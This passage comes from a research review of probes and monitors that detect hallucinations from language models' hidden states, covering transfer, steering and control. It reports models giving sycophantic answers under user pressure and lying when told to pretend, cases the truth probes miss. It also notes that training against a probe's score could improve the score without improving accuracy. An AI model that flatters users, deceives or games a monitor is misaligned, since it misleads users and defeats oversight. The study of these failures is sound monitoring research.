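Their main idea is to label the examples differently. They add the word "True" or "False" after each answer and train the probe to predict whether that word fits. For the capital of Australia, "True" fits after "Canberra" and "False" does not, while the reverse holds after "Sydney". Half of the examples with right answers and half of those with wrong answers are therefore labelled "fits", so the length or style of an answer cannot predict the label by itself.

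The table compares probes trained this way with probes trained on ordinary right/wrong labels. Both kinds are small neural networks.

| Model | Labels | TriviaQA (training data) | HaluEval questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | True/False | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2 2B | Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | True/False | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
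| Qwen2.5 3B | True/False | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The new labels improved transfer in five of six cases. The AUCs are modest but all clearly above chance, so small models contain some signal of error that carries over between sets of questions.

Bhandari and colleagues' explanation that the labels work by removing shortcuts is less certain. Suppose 80% of short answers are right and 80% of long ones are wrong. A probe that predicts "fits" for a short answer followed by "True" and for a long answer followed by "False" would be right 80% of the time without detecting whether the answer is true. A linear probe can't easily combine two features in this way, but a neural network can. The probes being compared also read different tokens (the added word and the end of the answer), which alone could explain some of the difference.

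Two papers on "hallucination neurons" show how much the choice of datasets matters. Both look for a small set of units inside the model whose activity predicts errors. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) trained such a detector on TriviaQA with Gemma 3 4B. It scored 0.87 on BioASQ, which contains biomedical questions, and 0.72 on an open version of Natural Questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested transfer between six domains, and the score fell from 0.78 within a domain to 0.56 across domains.

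How well a detector transfers also depends on its inputs. *TriLens* (2026) trained three detectors on each of four benchmarks and tested them on the other three. Its own method translates every layer's hidden state into next-token probabilities and measures their entropy. This method's average AUC fell from 0.91 on the training benchmark to 0.85 on the others, while SAPLMA's fell from 0.78 to 0.68. A detector given only measures of uncertainty may learn fewer of a dataset's peculiarities. Kossen and colleagues found that semantic entropy probes also transfer better, which fits this explanation.

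### Kinds of truth and kinds of lies

So far, "new data" has meant new questions about facts. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a wider range of statements, mainly with Llama-3.3-70B:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (statements that follow from others)
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
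- ethical (descriptions of acceptable or unacceptable behaviour)

Linear probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on and also worked well on the other four kinds. For example, a probe trained on definitions from a geometry book could, in effect, separate true from false claims about Frodo. The statements were supplied to the model, and most were written in matched pairs by another model, so this test is easier than finding a model's own mistakes.

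The probes failed on two kinds of lying. To test sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model a multiple-choice science question, then asked it again with an introduction from a user who claimed expertise and stated a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted that as a lie, since it had answered differently without the pressure. To test what they call expectation-inverted lying, they prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest. True statements then counted as lies because the user expected false ones.

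Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had AUCs of about 0.55 on both. Every label in the inverted set is reversed, so a probe that read only literal truth would have an AUC close to 0 there. An AUC near 0.5 means that the instruction to pretend changed the hidden states enough to disrupt the probe. A probe trained on the inverted set had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance, as one would expect if it had partly learned to flag true statements.

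The sycophancy result also matters for hallucination detectors because users often suggest wrong answers, and a detector trained on trivia may miss the error when the model agrees.

Training a model as an assistant seems to make probes trained on factual statements work less well on sycophantic answers. The probes scored 0.74 on these answers in versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models without that training, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the assistant versions.

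A single probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on all of them, including both kinds of lying. The failures therefore do not prove that a model has no general direction for truth. A probe trained on one kind of statement may find a mixture of general and specific directions, since either will separate its training examples. However, the joint probe's success doesn't show that it would work on kinds of data it wasn't trained on.

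Ying and colleagues also found a measure that explains nearly all the variation in transfer between pairs of datasets. For a probe with weights w_A and a second probe with weights w_B, trained on the test domain, it is

r = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. This measure explained 98% of the variation in AUC, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between the probes. The reason is that r equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the second probe is nearly perfect there, any probe whose scores agree with it must also do well. So the measure is useful for understanding a failure, but it can't warn of one in advance, because training the second probe requires labelled examples from the new domain.

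### Reworded statements

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tested a smaller change, keeping the facts but altering the wording. It added typos and stray punctuation to true and false statements, reversed their word order in the manner of Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"), negated them, and translated them into French and Spanish. The study covered ten models from four families. On SAPLMA's original statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had AUCs of at least 0.96. On all four datasets, the AUC fell as the text became less predictable to the model.

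The researchers trained a new probe on each altered version, so the drop in performance came from hidden states that separated true from false less well, not from the usual problem of applying an old probe to new data. Adding misspelled examples to the training set would therefore not be enough to fix it. Typos and odd word order may make a sentence harder for the model to interpret, which would have the same effect as weaker knowledge.

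Negation was an exception. Earlier work had found that SAPLMA's classifiers failed on negated sentences, but probes trained on negated sentences worked about as well as before. The signal was still present in the model's internal states, but the old probe used the wrong features to detect it.

When the text was reworded, the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, lost accuracy fastest as the text became less predictable, while the small Gemma-3 4B lost hardly any. Even on multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly, the AUC fell at much the same rate, though it started higher.

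### Other languages

The most careful of the language tests, *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026), found large differences between models. It used TruthfulQA in English and Arabic, with only the questions and reference answers translated. Six models then wrote their own answers in each language, and GPT-4o labelled them. The detector, a small neural network, took as input the token probabilities and the changes in hidden states and attention between layers.

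| Model | Arabic test, trained on Arabic | Arabic test, trained on English | English test, trained on English | English test, trained on Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allam 7B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Silma 9B | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Aya-23 8B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

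Changing the language lowered the AUC by about 0.12 to 0.13 on average. Phi-4-mini's AUC did not drop, while Silma's fell below chance in both directions. Allam and Silma are the two models built mainly for Arabic, so their English and Arabic hidden states may have less in common, but two models are too few to be sure.

The same facts appear in both versions of TruthfulQA, which makes the test easier than a real change of language. The researchers also rescaled each language's features separately, so that the two sets had the same distribution. A deployed detector could do this only after collecting a batch of answers in the new language.

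They included HalluScore, a set of questions written in Arabic, as a check that does not depend on translation. Detectors trained on English TruthfulQA had AUCs of 0.58 to 0.76 on it, compared with 0.57 to 0.80 for detectors trained on HalluScore. The similar ranges suggest good transfer, but some of the AUCs are imprecise because some language models got nearly every question wrong. The reported F1 score for Phi-4-mini implies that only about nine of its 206 test answers were correct, which gives an AUC a standard error of about 0.10.

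*MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports much higher figures. Its detector combines features from all layers with several classifiers. The table gives the detector's AUCs for Mistral-7B.

| Language | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Bangla | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Amharic | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The decline follows the amount of text the model probably learned from in each language. But the test is easy in several ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated finished answers and kept the English labels, so style differences between HaluEval's true and false answers could survive translation. The TriviaQA version has the same weakness, because its right answers are the reference answers and its wrong ones come from a small model, Gemma-2-2B. It is also unclear whether the detector was trained on English alone. If it was trained on all four languages,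 these are not transfer results. Alvi and colleagues also warn that translated benchmarks may miss features of naturally written Bangla and Amharic.

Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, trained linear probes on Hindi or English answers to questions about supplied passages and tested them on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English that many people in India type. With three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, probes trained on Hindi reached AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99, and those trained on English reached 0.88 to 0.94.

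These figures probably overstate the transfer, because Singh made the Hinglish items by replacing up to about 40% of the content words in the Hindi items with English ones. A Hindi-trained probe is therefore tested on lightly edited copies of its own training questions. Natural Hinglish also varies in spelling and in where speakers switch languages.

A bigger concern is that the labels depend on word overlap with a reference answer. By this measure, Mistral answered only 17 of 2,242 Hindi questions correctly, although the answers were in the passages. An answer in the wrong language or script would have no overlap with the reference, so the probes may partly be detecting which language the model answered in. An English-trained probe on Llama 3.1 scored 0.81 on English answers but 0.92 on Hinglish ones, which is consistent with an artefact of this kind.

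### Explanations for the conflicting results

The table lists the transfer results. "Without a shift" is the AUC of a detector trained and tested on the same kind of data, where the study reports one.

| Study | Training data | Test data | Type of error | AUC without a shift | AUC after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubanowska and colleagues, linear probe | RAGTruth | SQuAD | Faithfulness | 0.69–0.70 | 0.50–0.51 |
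| Rathmayr and colleagues | RAGTruth | HaluEval question answering | Faithfulness | – | 0.84–0.94 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | RAGTruth | HaluEval summaries | Faithfulness | – | 0.64–0.70 |
| Simhi and colleagues | Trivia, one prompt style | Trivia, another style | Factuality | – | Within 5% of the result without a shift |
| Bhandari and colleagues | TriviaQA | HaluEval questions, no passage | Factuality | – | 0.68–0.74 |
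| Bhandari and colleagues | TriviaQA | PopQA | Factuality | – | 0.57–0.68 |
| *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Factuality | – | 0.87 |
| *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* | One of six domains | The other five | Various | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| *TriLens* | One of four benchmarks | The other three | Various | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Ying and colleagues | Plain statements | Sycophantic answers | Agreeing with the user | Above 0.95 | About 0.55 |
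| Alansari and colleagues | English questions | Arabic questions | Factuality | 0.65–0.79 | 0.43–0.78 |
| Singh | Hindi or English | Synthetic Hinglish | Faithfulness | 0.89–0.98 | 0.88–0.99 |

The type of error does not explain the pattern. Detectors trained on the faithfulness errors in RAGTruth score anywhere from chance to 0.94 on other faithfulness data, and the scores of factuality probes vary almost as much.

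Model size also does not explain why some probes transfer and others do not. Probes on models with 2 to 4 billion parameters transferred between question sets, while probes on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models failed on SQuAD. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on invented entities in Llama-3.3-70B worked on mathematics problems. Other probes on the same model, trained on plain statements, missed sycophantic answers. None of these comparisons changes only model size, so size could still have a smaller effect.

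Answer format explains more of the loss. The smallest loss occurred when only the prompt changed, while Obeso and colleagues' probes lost about 0.10 when moved from trivia to long answers. RAGTruth responses are often paragraphs and SQuAD answers are a few words, a difference that would greatly affect a probe that reads only the last token. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained detectors on two datasets and tested them on a third. The detectors did not transfer reliably, and the paper also gives differences in format and error type as the likely reason. But format can't be the whole explanation, because observers trained partly on summaries did worst on HaluEval's summaries.

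Shortcuts can make transfer look worse or better than it is. The task rule raises a detector's score on RAGTruth but is useless on SQuAD, so the drop in score overstates the loss of any real signal. If two datasets share a shortcut, such as false answers being longer than true ones, a detector trained on one can score well on the other without detecting falsehood. PARALLAX's warning about supplied answers therefore applies to transfer tests too.

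Lee and colleagues tried to separate shortcuts from error type by comparing the directions that distinguish true from false answers. The directions from two halves of TruthfulQA, split by topic, were about seven times as similar as those from different datasets. They take this as a sign that datasets differ in the type of hallucination and not just in formatting. The evidence is weak because the two halves also share formatting and labelling rules, which would also make their directions similar.

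Training on broader data is the most promising remedy, though there is little direct evidence for it. Earlier work described by Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data, while those trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. Training on two datasets was not enough in the *PEP* experiments, nor was training on RAGTruth's three tasks. A convincing test would train a detector on dozens of tasks, then test it on errors with a cause excluded from training, such as pressure from the user.

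Until someone runs that test, a developer has to measure transfer on the intended task. This can be done with few labels. With 100 hallucinated and 100 correct answers, a detector performing at chance would have an AUC between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of samples, so the developer could distinguish it from one that still has an AUC of 0.75.

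## Intervention experiments on the detected signal

A hidden-state signal can predict errors without helping to cause them. To test whether a signal contributes to errors, researchers change it inside the model and check whether the answers change. Some of these interventions strongly affect whether a model answers or declines, but there is little evidence that they correct wrong answers. This limits what a control module can achieve by steering. The monitor can still be useful, because its warning can trigger a search or a refusal whether or not the signal causes errors.

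### Prediction and cause

Suppose a model gets most questions about obscure people wrong. Its hidden states reflect how rare a name is, so a probe that detects rarity will predict errors. But the errors occur because the model never learned the facts, and editing the hidden states to make a rare name look common would not supply them. The edit might only make the model guess where it would otherwise have declined to answer.

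The usual test is steering. One chooses a direction d, such as a probe's weights or the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers. During generation, one replaces the hidden state h with

h′ = h + αd

where α sets the strength and sign of the change. If d points from right answers toward wrong ones and helps to cause errors, a negative α should make the model more accurate.

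The opposite test, called ablation, removes the direction. If d has length 1, the new hidden state is

h′ = h − (h·d)d

For example, if h = (3, 1) and d = (1, 0), steering with α = 2 gives (5, 1) and ablation gives (0, 1). If the model behaves the same way after ablation, the direction was not necessary for that behaviour.

Researchers have to check the model's answers to tell whether steering affects hallucination, because steering can change the probe's score without changing the text. For the simple probe σ(w·h + b), adding αd to the hidden state h adds α(w·d) to the value inside the brackets, so a large enough α can move the score almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

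Both tests can mislead. Strongly shifting the activations in any direction may disrupt the model, so a convincing study also tests random directions for comparison. A null result may only mean that the researchers chose the wrong layer or token, or that other directions carry the same information.

### Steering toward true answers

The best-known positive result comes from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). The attention operation in each layer consists of several parallel parts called heads. Li and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each head of LLaMA-7B to distinguish true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly.

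They then changed the output x of the K heads with the most accurate probes, at every token the model generated:

x′ = x + ασθ

Here θ is the head's "truthful" direction and σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, so α is the number of standard deviations. On Alpaca, an early assistant model built from LLaMA, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

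This is good evidence that steering can change what a model asserts. However, TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and a model's training text often contains both the myth and its correction. Steering can favor one over the other, but it is less able to help when the model never learned the right answer. Li and colleagues found smaller gains on three other benchmarks.

Part of the gain may also come from the model answering fewer questions. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model that always gave this reply would score 100% on truthfulness. The researchers found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness, and suggest that users choose α according to which matters more to them.

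### Features for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions that indicate whether a model recognizes a name. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

For any one token, nearly all the a's are zero. The directions with nonzero a's, which researchers call features, often correspond to something a person can recognize.

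Researchers asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then looked for features that were active much more often on one group than on the other, for all four types of entity. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the invented title "20 Angry Men".

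The researchers found these features in the base model and then tested them on the assistant version, using 100 questions about unknown entities:

- Adding the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question.
- Removing that direction from the model's weights, so that no layer could write it into the hidden states, made refusals much rarer.
- Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model first declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, and then made up an answer when steered.

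So these directions help cause refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the interventions were crude, since the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state. The interventions could make the model invent an answer instead of refusing, or refuse a question about a famous player that it would otherwise have answered, but they did not make it more knowledgeable.

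Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, seems to have a similar mechanism in which declining is the default. Features that promote "I can't answer" are active for almost any user question, and known-entity features, which respond to familiar names, suppress them. The model declines to answer when asked which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown name, plays. Artificially activating the known-entity features makes it name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. The mechanism is only partly understood, because activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan.

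The same mechanism may explain some natural hallucinations. Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous one that he did not write. The known-entity features were weakly active, probably because the model recognized the name, even though it could not recall a paper. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. A monitor that reads them would therefore be better at detecting unfamiliar names than wrong facts about familiar ones. This fits the earlier finding that detectors do badly on errors that come from associations with the subject. These errors are more common for popular subjects.

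### Hallucination-associated neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for the signal in single neurons. A neuron here is one of the intermediate numbers in the small network that each layer applies to a token's vector. The researchers sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept 1,000 examples that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they measured

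c = ‖the neuron's output‖ / ‖the small network's total output‖

at the answer tokens. They then fitted a logistic regression with the penalty λΣ|wⱼ|, which sets most weights to exactly zero. The neurons that kept positive weights made up between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 3,000 of all neurons, depending on the model.

Classifiers using only these neurons were 70% to 84% accurate on TriviaQA across six models, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. To test whether the neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activity by a factor between 0 (off) and 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more compliant. They more often accepted false premises (describing cats' feathers, for example), gave up correct answers when a user objected, followed misleading passages, and obeyed harmful requests. The pattern was uneven, and for the smallest model,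 Gemma-3-4B, agreement with a user's objections first rose and then fell.

So the neurons seem to influence a general tendency to go along with the prompt, which would be a poor target for a repair. The tests count following a misleading passage as a fault, but a system that summarizes a supplied document is supposed to follow that document. Suppressing the neurons could therefore reduce factuality errors and increase faithfulness errors. Gao and colleagues conclude that simply turning the neurons up or down is not enough for effective control.

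A replication on Gemma 3 4B supports that conclusion. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* reports that suppressing nine such neurons lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, and doubling their activity lowered it to 49.0%. Some of the lost answers may have become refusals, which the grading rule counts as incorrect. Accuracy was 48.2% when the intervention targeted random neurons from the same layers. If those neurons were suppressed, as seems likely, general damage could account for more than half of the drop from suppressing the original nine. The study did not test how the interventions affected the model's other abilities.

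The effect may be small partly because the neurons have near-duplicates. Of 22 neurons selected across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the method had not selected. A detector needs only one neuron from such a group, but an intervention may have to change all of them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, similarly found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

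### Detection without correction

The most direct test of whether a probe's own direction can repair wrong answers is from Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*. They used seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters and 500 questions from TriviaQA. The procedure was as follows:

1. Have the model answer each question, always choosing the most probable token, and mark the answer by exact match.
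2. Save the hidden states just before the answer (position 0) and at its first four tokens (positions 1 to 4).
3. Train a logistic regression to predict wrong answers, and find the layer where it works best.
4. Compute the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers at that layer.
5. Add this direction at position 0, at strengths of −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations, and let the model answer again.

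Steering did not correct a single wrong answer in any of the 42 configurations (seven models at six strengths each). Steering at the last layer instead did not help either.

The accuracies imply about 2,400 wrong answers across the seven models, so more than 14,000 steered attempts all failed. These failures are weaker evidence against steering in general than their number suggests. Pythia-160M answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly, and it probably had no right answer to recover for most of the others. Six of the seven were base models, which had not been trained to decline questions as assistants are. Even if steering had made a model admit ignorance, exact matching would have counted this as a failure. The intervention also changed only one layer at one position, while Li and colleagues changed several attention heads at every token.

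The exact zero is also suspicious. The correction rate would have been 0% if steering had left every answer unchanged, and Roy and colleagues do not report how often the text changed. They also report 0% when the models chose tokens at random according to their probabilities. Resampling a wrong answer should sometimes produce the right one even without steering, especially for the strongest model, so the steering or the grading may have been faulty. The experiment is a reason not to assume that a probe's direction can be used to control a model's output, but it does not establish that steering cannot correct errors.

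### Output confidence in short and long answers

Roy and colleagues also compared their probes with output confidence, adjusted for the length of the answer.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on trivia | Probe AUC | Output confidence AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
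| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence had a higher AUC than the probes in five of the seven models, by 0.023 to 0.101. (The abstract gives a gap of 0.157 for Pythia-6.9B, but the AUCs in the results table differ by 0.101.) With 500 questions, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.03 to 0.04, so only the gaps for the two largest models are clearly more than noise. The probes did worse in these five models even though the comparison uses their best layer and position.

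However, these probes were weak. Each had only about 400 training examples, and none targeted the exact answer tokens, where Orgad and colleagues' probes beat output confidence on trivia.

Output confidence is a strong competitor to internal-state monitors on trivia because a short answer contains little except the fact. If a model asked for the capital of Connecticut gives "Hartford" a probability of 0.3, the low number mostly reflects doubt about the capital. In a longer text, this doubt is harder to detect because ordinary choices of wording also lower the probability. Suppose one token in a 20-token sentence determines whether the sentence is true, and the other 19 each have a probability of 0.8. The geometric mean is 0.81 if the important token has a probability of 0.95, and 0.76 if it has a probability of 0.3. But the mean is also 0.76 if the important token has a probability of 0.95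 and the others are slightly less predictable, at 0.75 each.

Looking only at the important token avoids the averaging, but the model still spreads its probability wherever several true continuations are possible. A probe trained on labelled details can learn to ignore this uncertainty, which is probably one reason Obeso and colleagues' linear probe did much better than token entropy on long answers. Their much larger training set must also have helped. Output confidence is therefore a sensible first choice for short answers, but a trained probe is probably worth the effort for long ones.

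### A known-entity feature in a larger model

The models in *Detection Without Correction* are small and old. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino repeated Ferrando and colleagues' search on Qwen3.6-27B, a recent model trained to reason before it answers. The best single sparse autoencoder feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUC of 0.814. On the hidden states, logistic regression reached 0.887 and a difference of means reached 0.859, so the sparse autoencoder made the signal easier to interpret but did not improve detection.

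Steering this feature had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched what it knew. Vicentino then removed 200 features at once, about 0.3% of the dictionary. This changed the model's behaviour far more than removing 200 random features did, by 4 to 8 standard deviations, which could easily have passed for success. But when Claude graded the answers about known entities, the results were worse:

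| Answers about known entities | Before | After removing 200 features |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8% | 0% |
| Incorrect | 62% | 77% |
| Neither | 30% | 23% |

If "neither" mostly means refusals, the model refused less often on entities it knew, as a well-calibrated model should. Counting only refusals would then have made the intervention look like an improvement, even though it produced more false answers and no correct ones.

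The starting figures are strange, since a model should get more than 8% of answers right on known entities. The model may have recognized the names without having learned the facts in question, as in the Karpathy example, or the labels or grading may have been poor. Either way, an intervention study has to count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

### Truth directions and personas

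Giving a model a persona, or assigned character, is another way to test whether a truth signal affects the answer, because a persona can make the model assert things it would normally reject. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models classified as true 41% to 89% of the falsehoods believed at the time, up from 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes' scores also moved toward "true".

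Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the model's answers by only 0% to 13%. For instance, if the persona had raised acceptance from 5% to 60%, a 13% reduction of that rise would leave acceptance at about 53%. If the persona changes the answers by changing what the model represents as true, as it appears to, removing these directions should have undone most of the effect.

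Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. Its scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. So a probe can track an answer closely while the model computes that answer mostly from something else. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism. Ghosh tested only linear probes, and a truth signal that is nonlinear or spread over many directions could survive the ablation.

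A persona might also make a model more willing to accept any falsehood, regardless of what the character would believe. *when role playing do models believe what they say* controls for this by comparing falsehoods that people believed in the character's era with other falsehoods on the same topics, which the character should reject.

### Uses for a signal that is not causal

A monitor can work even if its signal has no causal effect on the model's output, as long as the control module acts on the answer rather than the hidden states. If a probe flags a court case, for example, a lookup can correct an error that steering cannot, because the lookup supplies a fact the model may never have learned. To make a model decline, a system can replace the draft with "I don't know", as Obeso and colleagues did in their SimpleQA test. Replacing the draft is easier to check than adding a vector twice as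 long as the hidden state, and it does not affect the rest of the conversation.

Roy and colleagues think probes are most useful for flagging a question before the model answers it. In their data, this early signal was weak. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC was 0.630 before the answer and 0.601 at the answer's fourth token. The early advantage was statistically significant in two of the seven models (p = 0.012 and 0.038), but neither result remains significant after a standard correction for seven tests, which requires the smallest p-value to be below about 0.007. Other probes have done much better before the answer, including on models of the same size. Roy and colleagues argue that output-based methods cannot give such an early warning, but the model's probabilities for the first answer token are available at the same time as the hidden state. A short answer also takes little time to generate, so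 a system could draft and score it before deciding whether to show it.

The main risk is that the link between the signal and the errors can change. If a probe measures a by-product of uncertainty, a new persona, a model update or pressure from a user may change the answers without changing the by-product, or the reverse. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas, and warns that probes and steering vectors may work less well for personas other than the standard assistant. This risk matters more if developers use a probe's score as a training reward, since training might improve the score without making the answers more accurate. Developers who use the probe only for monitoring can manage the risk by remeasuring its error rates after each change to the model or its instructions.

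## Experiments in which a detector controls the model

When a detector flags a claim, a control module can withhold it, search for evidence, run a stronger check or have the model revise its answer. Developers can also use the detector's scores to retrain the model. The detector's AUC does not measure how well any of these actions work. In experiments on whole systems, the share of errors removed is usually much smaller than the share the detector catches, because the model often can't produce the right answer even after a warning. False alarms also make some correct answers worse.

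Withholding answers is the simplest action, but it removed more than half of the correct answers in Obeso and colleagues' test on SimpleQA. The other actions are meant to keep them.

### Searching when the model is uncertain

Searching before every answer takes time, and the results can mislead the model. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), retrieved text supplies missing facts but adds uncertainty when it is irrelevant, incomplete or contradictory. A search is useful only if it removes more uncertainty than it adds. Adaptive retrieval therefore searches only when a signal suggests that the model lacks the answer. One simple signal is how obscure the subject is.

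Three systems from 2024 take the signal from inside the model:

- *DRAGIN* (2024) checks the text as the model writes it. An earlier system, FLARE, searched whenever the model gave a token a low probability, which also happens with harmless choices of wording. *Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents DRAGIN as an improvement on FLARE. It combines token uncertainty with attention weights, and also uses attention to choose the words of the search query.
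- *SeaKR* (2024) computes an uncertainty score from the model's internal states before each step of reasoning, and searches if the score is high. It uses the same score to rank the passages it finds and to produce the final answer. This has a risk, because a misleading passage can also make a model more certain.
- *Probing-RAG* (2024) adds a small neural network to Gemma-2B. The network reads hidden states from every second layer, starting at layer 6 of 18, and predicts whether the model needs another search.

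Accuracy depends on how the system searches as well as when. Replacing DRAGIN's keyword search with a search based on learned text vectors lowered LLaMA-2 13B's accuracy on HotpotQA from 31.4% to 26.4%. DRAGIN also needs attention weights, which many commercial interfaces do not provide.

Output confidence is a simpler trigger. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) has the model draft an answer and computes

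u = −(1/T) log P(answer | question)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, u is about 0.34. The system searches when u is above a threshold. On HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a higher threshold let more questions skip the search but steadily lowered the accuracy of the answers given without one. The developer therefore has to decide how much accuracy a saved search is worth. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey, describes several systems built on the idea that internal states reflect confidence more faithfully than the model's output does. For short answers, though, output confidence often does as well.

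Recent results suggest that adaptive retrieval saves effort more reliably than it raises accuracy. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) tested a system called Realm-Retrieve on models that reason at length. The models wrote 9,489 reasoning tokens on average, 16% fewer than with an older method, IRCoT. In one example, the model had to name the director of the Best Picture winner from the year the Berlin Wall fell. The model recalled the year, 1989, with low uncertainty, so the system did not search. When the model named *Driving Miss Daisy*, its uncertainty score rose from 0.31 to 0.68. This rise triggered a search, and a second search found the director. Total search time was half that of IRCoT. In 12% of cases on one benchmark, a failed search made the reasoning 8% longer.

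*Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) let a model decide whether to search while solving school mathematics problems. The model searched on only 92 of 1,319 problems, and accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.2%. The paper attributes the gain more to the reflection involved in deciding whether to search than to the retrieved text. That may be right, but the gain is only about 14 problems, which could be chance.

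The opposite failure is not searching when necessary. *Look It Up* (2025) gave GPT-5 and Claude models questions that they could answer correctly only with a web search. The models were reasonably accurate when they searched, but sometimes they didn't search. Repeated searches did not consistently help, and often meant that the first search had failed.

A system also shouldn't rely on the same uncertainty score to decide whether a search has worked. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that standard scores may stay low even when the retrieved evidence contradicts the answer. A verifier that compares the answer with the evidence would be a better check.

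### Combining hidden states with written reasoning

A model can be confident in a faulty calculation, and it can reason consistently from a false premise. Hidden states may reveal little about the first kind of error, and a check of the written reasoning may miss the second. Song, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency*, built a detector that uses both sources. For each question, the language model produces three texts:

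1. A direct answer, without reasoning.
2. An answer with step-by-step reasoning.
3. A guess at the original question, based only on the direct answer.

The third text tests whether the answer fits the question. If a model answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, it might infer that the question was about Australia's largest city.

The detector cuts the reasoning into short pieces at words such as "therefore" and "because", turns each piece into a vector, and compresses the sequence into a single vector r. It separately combines the model's representations of the question, the direct answer and the guessed question into H. A small neural network f then computes a gate

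g = σ(f(H))

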